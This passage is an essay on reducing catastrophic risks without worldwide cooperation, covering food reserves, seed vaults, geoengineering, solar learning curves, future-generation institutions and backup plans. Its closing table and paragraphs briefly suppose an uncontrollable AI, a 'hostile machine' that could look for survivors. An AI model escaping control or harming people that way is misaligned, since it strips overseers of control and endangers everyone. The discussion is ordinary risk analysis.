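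In their *Reply to Burgess et al*, Kemp and colleagues maintain that catastrophic climate risks are "neglected, plausible, and safe to study". Moderate emissions don't guarantee moderate warming. *Climate Endgame* cites an 18 per cent chance that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the planet by more than 4.5°C, rather than the 3°C the IPCC considers most likely. Burgess and colleagues have the better case on emissions, but they agree that researchers should study unlikely catastrophes.

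Lost income by itself would make little difference to humanity's chances of survival. If the world economy grows by 2 per cent a year, losing 15 per cent of income sets it back about eight years. Even if safety depended entirely on wealth, as in the growth model, eight more years at a risk of one in six per century would reduce humanity's chances of survival by about 1.5 per cent.

Conflict could matter more. If warming made every other existential risk 10 per cent more likely for the next century, r would rise from 16.7 to 18.3 per cent, an increase about seventeen times as large as Ord's estimate for climate change. But the 10 per cent is only an assumption, and the true figure could be close to zero or several times higher.

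## What can survival planning rely on if worldwide cooperation is unreliable?

Some protections against a global catastrophe need only one government. Stored grain, for example, can feed the people nearby whether or not other countries have stored any. Other protections need a few powerful states, a market big enough to make a new product cheap, or laws that later governments will keep. The more people a protection depends on, the more it suffers from the problems that have weakened climate policy.

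### Food, seeds and shelters

Finland kept large emergency stores after the Cold War, when Sweden and others ran theirs down. Finland's reserves hold enough grain for nine months and enough oil and gas for five, as Hivert reported in *Finland's strategic reserves model sets an example for Europe in crisis preparedness* (2026). The state shares the work with farmers, cooperatives and private companies, according to Népszava's *Finnország minden válságra tartalékokat halmoz fel, az Európai Unió is tanulna tőle* (2026), so businesses that already handle such goods hold much of the stock. The reserves also include seed and medicines.

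Sweden is rebuilding its emergency grain stores, and the first are in place in the north of the country, the farming magazine Jordbruksaktuellt reports in *Beredskapslager på plats i norr*. The authorities have started looking for a mill to process the grain, according to the magazine's *Nästa steg i beredskapsarbetet i norr*. In November 2026 parliament passed a law requiring local and regional authorities to get better at keeping essential services running in a crisis. *Sweden Plans to Keep Crisis Meals Coming* (Teige, 2026) reports that the government wants schools, care homes and hospitals to be able, within five years, to serve meals for two weeks using only supplies they have on hand. The Nordic countries also signed a joint declaration on security of supply (Regeringskansliet, *Nordisk deklaration om försörjningsberedskap undertecknad*, 2026), but each country could have built up its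 grain stores without it.

These governments are mostly preparing for war or a blockade. A nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight, could ruin harvests for several years. If Finland's harvest halved and it could import nothing, nine months of stored grain would cover the shortfall for a year and a half. People could make it last longer by eating grain normally fed to livestock. Researchers have also proposed growing seaweed and making sugar from wood in converted paper mills, but nobody has fed a country that way.

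Norway's seed vault on Svalbard, in the Arctic, is the best evidence that a store can undo a disaster. Since 2008 it has kept duplicates from the world's seed banks. After war cut researchers off from their collection near Aleppo, they withdrew their duplicates in 2015, grew them in Lebanon and Morocco, and later sent fresh seed back to the vault.

Refuges are harder to judge. Finland has civil-defence shelters for about 4.8 million of its 5.6 million people, but people could stay in them for days or weeks, not years. A remote island that grows its own food might do better. New Zealand exports far more food than it eats and kept Covid-19 out for long periods. But it closed its only oil refinery in 2022, so during a long isolation its farmers might not have enough diesel to harvest their crops.

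Stores and refuges protect whoever owns them, and a country like Finland has only about one in 1,500 of the world's people. If a few dozen countries were well stocked, human extinction would be much less likely, but most of humanity could still starve.

### Few dangers are like asteroids

An asteroid impact is a prime example of a danger that one state can address, as NASA's DART mission showed. NASA has budgeted about $1.2 billion for NEO Surveyor, a space telescope that will look for asteroids that are hard to see from the ground. Defence is easier because asteroids can't take evasive action.

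Solar geoengineering, which means reflecting some sunlight away from the Earth, resembles asteroid deflection in that it is cheap for a large economy and a few states could start it. But unlike deflecting an asteroid, it would change the sunlight that every country receives.

### Who could dim the sun?

The best-understood method of deliberately cooling the planet imitates volcanic eruptions. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo put sulphur into the upper atmosphere, where it formed fine droplets that cooled the planet for a year or two. Aircraft could release sulphur there continuously.

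*Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?* (Horton, Smith and Keith, 2025) identifies who could use this method to make the world 1°C cooler by mid-century than it would otherwise be. This would take 1 million to 10 million tonnes of sulphur a year and perhaps a hundred to several hundred aircraft of a kind that doesn't yet exist. The direct cost would be tens of billions of dollars a year. About ten states have the aerospace industry to build such a fleet, including France, India and Brazil. A billionaire could perhaps afford one, but the manufacturers depend too heavily on their governments to build it if those governments objected.

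Horton and colleagues think only the United States and China could go ahead against strong opposition, and nobody can say whether either could stop the other. They don't recommend the scheme, which would cool the planet by about 0.5°C a decade, more than twice as fast as it is now warming. They consider that rate risky in itself. SRM360's *Unilateral Deployment* agrees that few countries could act alone on this scale, and adds that even those would face significant constraints.

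The incentives for spraying are nearly the reverse of those for cutting emissions. Suppose ten countries want different amounts of cooling, from 0.1°C to 1.0°C in equal steps. If each can afford to do all the cooling alone, the country that wants the most keeps spraying until it gets 1.0°C. The average country wanted 0.55°C, and the other nine all get more than they wanted. The economist Martin Weitzman called such a country a free driver. Horton and colleagues' findings suggest that a small state is less likely to do this on a whim, but that the situation is more dangerous if Washington and Beijing disagree.

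Funding for technology to cool the planet is growing faster than the rules to govern it. The start-up Stardust has raised $75 million to develop reflective particles and hopes to sell to governments (Young, *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*, 2026). Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency is spending £56.8 million on research into cooling methods and how to govern them. In October 2026, more than 250 people met in Reykjavik to discuss deliberate intervention in the climate and were deeply divided over funding, governance and deployment (Heatmap News, *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland*, 2026). A few years earlier, hundreds of researchers had signed a call to end public funding for such research. Lazard argues in *Planetary Power* (2026) that states and companies increasingly treat the technology as a source of strategic advantage.

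ARIA paid for a test of whether governments could agree on rules. In three two-day simulations, 35 academics, campaigners and policy experts played governments and other parties, each with aims and red lines. ARIA's *Who decides?* (2026) reports that none of the three groups agreed on a framework. Players focused more on rivalry and sovereignty than on the climate. They kept the distinction between research and deployment vague to protect their own experiments, and often ignored the scientists in the room. Role-play by 35 people can't predict what real governments would do, but governments have behaved similarly at climate conferences.

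In climate models, moderate geoengineering consistently reduces climate risks, according to the Salata Institute (2024), a Harvard climate centre. It would also alter regional rainfall, and it is no substitute for cutting emissions because carbon dioxide would keep accumulating and making the oceans more acidic. Aircraft would have to keep spraying until people had removed enough of the gas. If each year brought a 1 per cent chance of a war or political collapse that stopped the flights, the programme would have only a 37 per cent chance of running for a century without a break, and a long break would bring back the hidden warming within years. A few countries could start geoengineering, but continuing it safely would require a very long period of political stability.

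### Making protection cheap enough to spread

People who buy solar panels to save money cut emissions without any treaty. Panels became cheap because manufacturers learned by making them. A learning curve describes this process. Each time the total number ever made doubles, the price falls by a roughly constant percentage:

price = starting price × x^(−b)

Here x is total production so far, as a multiple of the starting amount, and b measures how fast producers learn. If the price falls by 20 per cent with each doubling, b is about 0.32. After ten doublings, the price is 11 per cent of its starting level.

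For nearly half a century, the price of solar panels has fallen by 20 to 25 per cent with each doubling of cumulative production. In today's money, a panel cost more than $100 per watt of capacity in the mid-1970s and about 10 cents in 2024.

But somebody has to buy the early devices while they are still expensive. Suppose a clean device costs $100, a dirty one costs $50, and a million clean ones have already been made. If the clean device's cost falls 20 per cent each time total production doubles, it will match the dirty one's when total production reaches about 8.6 million. Covering the difference on every sale until then would cost about $107 million, or $14 a device. One country could pay that, and the rest of the world would then switch for its own benefit.

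A handful of governments created the early market for solar panels. The American space programme and energy department bought early panels, and Japan subsidised rooftop panels in the 1990s. From 2000 Germany made grid companies buy solar power at a high fixed price for twenty years and charged electricity customers for it. Chinese manufacturers built enormous factories to meet the demand, with help from the state. Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018) estimated that policies to expand the market caused about 60 per cent of the fall in panel costs between 1980 and 2012. Cheaper panels can now spread through self-interest. Pakistan imported about 17 gigawatts of them in 2024, largely because its grid electricity had become so expensive.

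The fall in solar prices is the strongest example of climate progress without enforceable cooperation, and planners could copy the method behind it. Early government orders could bring down the prices of air filters, comfortable masks and fast tests, which would make a pandemic easier to contain. But the method works best for small products that factories make in large numbers. Nuclear power stations, which are mostly built one at a time, have often become more expensive. Cheap clean products also don't remove dirty ones, and the world has added solar power at record speed while burning more coal, oil and gas.

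Learning curves can make harmful technologies cheaper as well as useful ones. The equipment for reading and writing DNA has also become far cheaper, which helps both vaccine developers and anyone trying to build a dangerous virus.

### Selling survival as something else

*The Far Future Argument for Confronting Catastrophic Threats to Humanity* (Baum, 2015) proposes protecting the far future through actions that people will take for other reasons, such as buying solar panels. Baum believes that the far future matters enormously but that few people will make sacrifices for it. One study he cites found that people discount lives saved in 20 years by 25 per cent a year, and lives saved in 100 years by 8 per cent a year. At those rates, one life saved today counts for as much as about 87 saved in 20 years, or 2,200 saved in a century.

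Baum notes that nearly all the known risks could strike soon, so people who care only about themselves and their children already have a reason to reduce them. The few exceptions include the slow warming of the Sun and any trouble from radio messages sent to very distant aliens. Many precautions also have co-benefits, which are advantages unrelated to catastrophe. Insulated buildings save money, and better public health services treat ordinary diseases. Planners can also add protection to things people are already doing, which Baum calls mainstreaming. For example, a coastal town redrawing its street plan can take storm surges into account.

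Some precautions have no such appeal. Baum's examples include permanently blockading large islands to keep out disease, giving up a promising technology, and drilling into supervolcanoes to draw off their heat. Baum thinks these may make sense only to someone who cares about the far future. The same 2015 list included rebuilding the world economy without fossil fuels, but cheap solar power and batteries have since moved part of that task into the easy group, which suggests that the division isn't fixed.

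Baum thinks ordinary motives could probably justify reducing most of the total risk, but this estimate comes from a survey of examples, not from measurement. Precautions taken for everyday reasons also tend to be only as large as those reasons justify. Storing two weeks of school meals, for example, is sensible against a cyberattack or a blocked port but would help very little in a nuclear winter.

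### Can a government bind its successors?

Some precautions have to last longer than any government. Climate laws are the most common way of trying to ensure this. Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 requires the government to set a legal cap on emissions for each five-year period, years in advance and with advice from an independent committee. Britain met the first three caps, which ran to 2022. But in 2025 the Conservative Party, which had supported the act, promised to repeal it, which would take only an ordinary majority in parliament.

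A constitution is harder to change than an ordinary law. In 2021 Germany's Constitutional Court ruled that the country's climate law left too much of the burden of cutting emissions until after 2030, and so threatened young people's future freedom. Within months parliament raised the 2030 target from a 55 per cent cut in emissions to 65 per cent, and moved the net zero date from 2050 to 2045. The ruling clearly led parliament to strengthen its targets, though meeting them will be harder than setting them.

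A 2015 Welsh law requires public bodies to consider the long-term effects of what they do. It also created a Future Generations Commissioner to represent future people by advising these bodies and reviewing their work. They must respond publicly to the commissioner's recommendations but can reject them. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed a motorway around Newport that would have cost more than £1 billion, and the Welsh government cancelled it in 2019. The first minister, Mark Drakeford, cited both the cost and the environmental damage, so it is unclear whether her opposition was decisive. Israel's parliament created a similar office in 2001 but let it lapse about five years later.

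Such an office represents future people from outside the group making a decision. The Japanese "Future Design" movement, which the economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo founded, instead asks some participants within the group to speak as members of a later generation.

A laboratory game with Japanese students in 2014 tested whether people leave more for later generations when someone negotiates on those generations' behalf. Each group of three represented one generation and chose between sharing 3,600 yen and sharing 2,700. Taking the larger sum reduced both options by 900 yen for every later group. Five generations that always took the larger sum would earn 9,000 yen in total, while five that always took the smaller would earn 13,500. Ordinary groups chose the smaller sum 7 times out of 25 (28 per cent). Groups in which one member had to negotiate for later generations chose it 21 times out of 35 (60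 per cent). The other two members of these groups were also more inclined to choose the smaller sum than ordinary players were.

That is a large effect from a few lines of instructions, but it comes from only 12 chains of groups, and each group could see what earlier ones had chosen. Shahrier, Kotani and Saijo (2017), in *Intergenerational sustainability dilemma and the degree of capitalism in societies*, ran a similar game in Bangladesh and found that the imaginary future generation made no difference among city dwellers. Villagers chose the sustainable option much more often than city dwellers did. Shahen, Kotani and Saijo (2021), in *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations*, had more success with a one-player version in which the player first imagined being in the next generation and then made the real choice.

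The town of Yahaba in northern Japan has used the method for real decisions. According to *Here come the Time Rebels!* (2020), the method led residents to agree to a 6 per cent rise in water charges to repair old pipes, and the mayor opened a Future Strategy Office in 2019. Ritsuji Yoshioka, a town official, gives a somewhat different account in an article for the Japan Economic Foundation. The town asked 1,000 people what they wanted, and they said lower charges and safe, good-tasting water. A smaller group then toured the waterworks, studied the state of the pipes and recommended adding 200 yen to the bill, before anyone had asked them to play future people.

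Information and discussion therefore explain much of the willingness to pay. Yoshioka thinks the role-play also led the group to take a longer view. The 200 yen would have replaced only a few hundred metres of pipe, and the group began discussing how to pay for replacing the whole network every 70 years when they took the role of residents of 2060. In Suita, near Osaka, researchers sent a survey to 2,000 households, and the University of Osaka (2025) reports that considering the question from a future perspective changed people's views on maintaining the water system.

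Future Design can apparently change decisions that a town makes for itself. The game removed free-riding by having each generation decide as a single group, and a town council works in much the same way. We therefore can't infer from either whether a diplomat representing people living in 2100 would influence a delegation from an oil-exporting state.

### America's catastrophe assessment

In 2022 the US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act with support from both parties. The act makes the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) responsible for a study of global catastrophic and existential risks over the next 30 years, which the research organisation RAND carried out (RAND, 2024). It also calls for a strategy to meet people's basic needs after a catastrophe. Pielke (2024) notes in *Global Existential Risks* that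 the act defines existential risk as the potential for human extinction, which leaves out a permanent collapse or tyranny that people survive.

RAND examined six dangers: asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, severe pandemics, nuclear war, rapid climate change and artificial intelligence. It concluded that human activity is raising the risk from the last four.

One law had secured an assessment that no voter was demanding, but the assessment didn't oblige anyone to reduce a risk, and the law couldn't make the next administration value prevention. In March 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to shift more responsibility for preparedness to states and local governments, an approach better suited to floods than to a nuclear winter. A month later FEMA cancelled its main grant programme for preventing disaster damage, a decision that a federal court later ruled unlawful.

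### Does a backup plan weaken prevention?

Critics of backup plans worry that people who feel protected will take more risks, as homeowners may build on a flood plain once it has a wall. This worry is strongest for geoengineering. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* (2026) asks how to ensure that it doesn't distract people from cutting emissions, and describes bills in many American states to ban or restrict it. In a German experiment, people who had learned about the technology bought more carbon offsets than others did, perhaps because it alarmed them. But this result may not apply to oil producers, who have far more to gain from a reason for delay than the participants did.

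Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020) give the usual answer, which is that humanity has several layers of protection. A catastrophe causes extinction only if people fail to prevent it, fail to stop it spreading and then fail to survive it. If the chances of these failures are 20, 50 and 10 per cent, the overall risk is 1 per cent, and halving any one of them halves the overall risk.

The same arithmetic can be used to estimate the effect of complacency. Suppose food stores cut the last figure from 10 to 5 per cent, but make governments so careless that the first rises from 20 to 25 per cent. The risk of extinction still falls, to about 0.6 per cent. The stores would increase that risk only if carelessness raised the first figure above 40 per cent. However, the chance of a catastrophe that kills a great many people has also risen by a quarter, which the extinction risk alone does not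 show.

Layers of protection can also compete for money and attention, though the sums are small at present. ARIA's whole programme costs less than a thousandth of what the world spends on clean energy each year. The objection that a backup weakens prevention is strong for geoengineering, which can serve as an excuse to keep burning coal, but weak for grain stores, because a nine-month supply of rye would make hardly anyone willing to risk a nuclear war.

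### What still takes broad cooperation

The table sets out what remains for the main dangers after one country, or a few, have done what they can.

| Danger | What one or a few countries can do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroids | Find them and deflect most of them | Agreement on missions that put other countries at risk, or use nuclear explosives |
| Climate change | Make clean technology cheap, cool the planet for a while | Bringing emissions to net zero, including from cement, flying and cleared forests |
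| Engineered pandemics | Store masks, develop vaccines quickly, close an island's borders | Keeping the means to make a deadly virus from anyone who would use it |
| Nuclear war | Store food, build shelters, reduce their own arsenals | Restraint by every nuclear-armed state |
| Loss of control over AI | Regulate the companies on their own territory | Keeping any capable developer anywhere from building an uncontrollable system |

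No option here reliably prevents an epidemic, a war or a hostile machine, because a single laboratory, government or company could undo everyone else's restraint. Stockpiles and shelters would help people live through an epidemic or a war that had already begun, but they offer little protection against a hostile machine that could look for survivors. Reaching net zero also requires nearly every country to take part, but a country that refuses only slows the others down.

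Broad cooperation does not have to include every government. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and few companies can build the most advanced AI. These groups are far smaller than a climate conference, but their members are mostly rivals, and each can do enormous damage alone.
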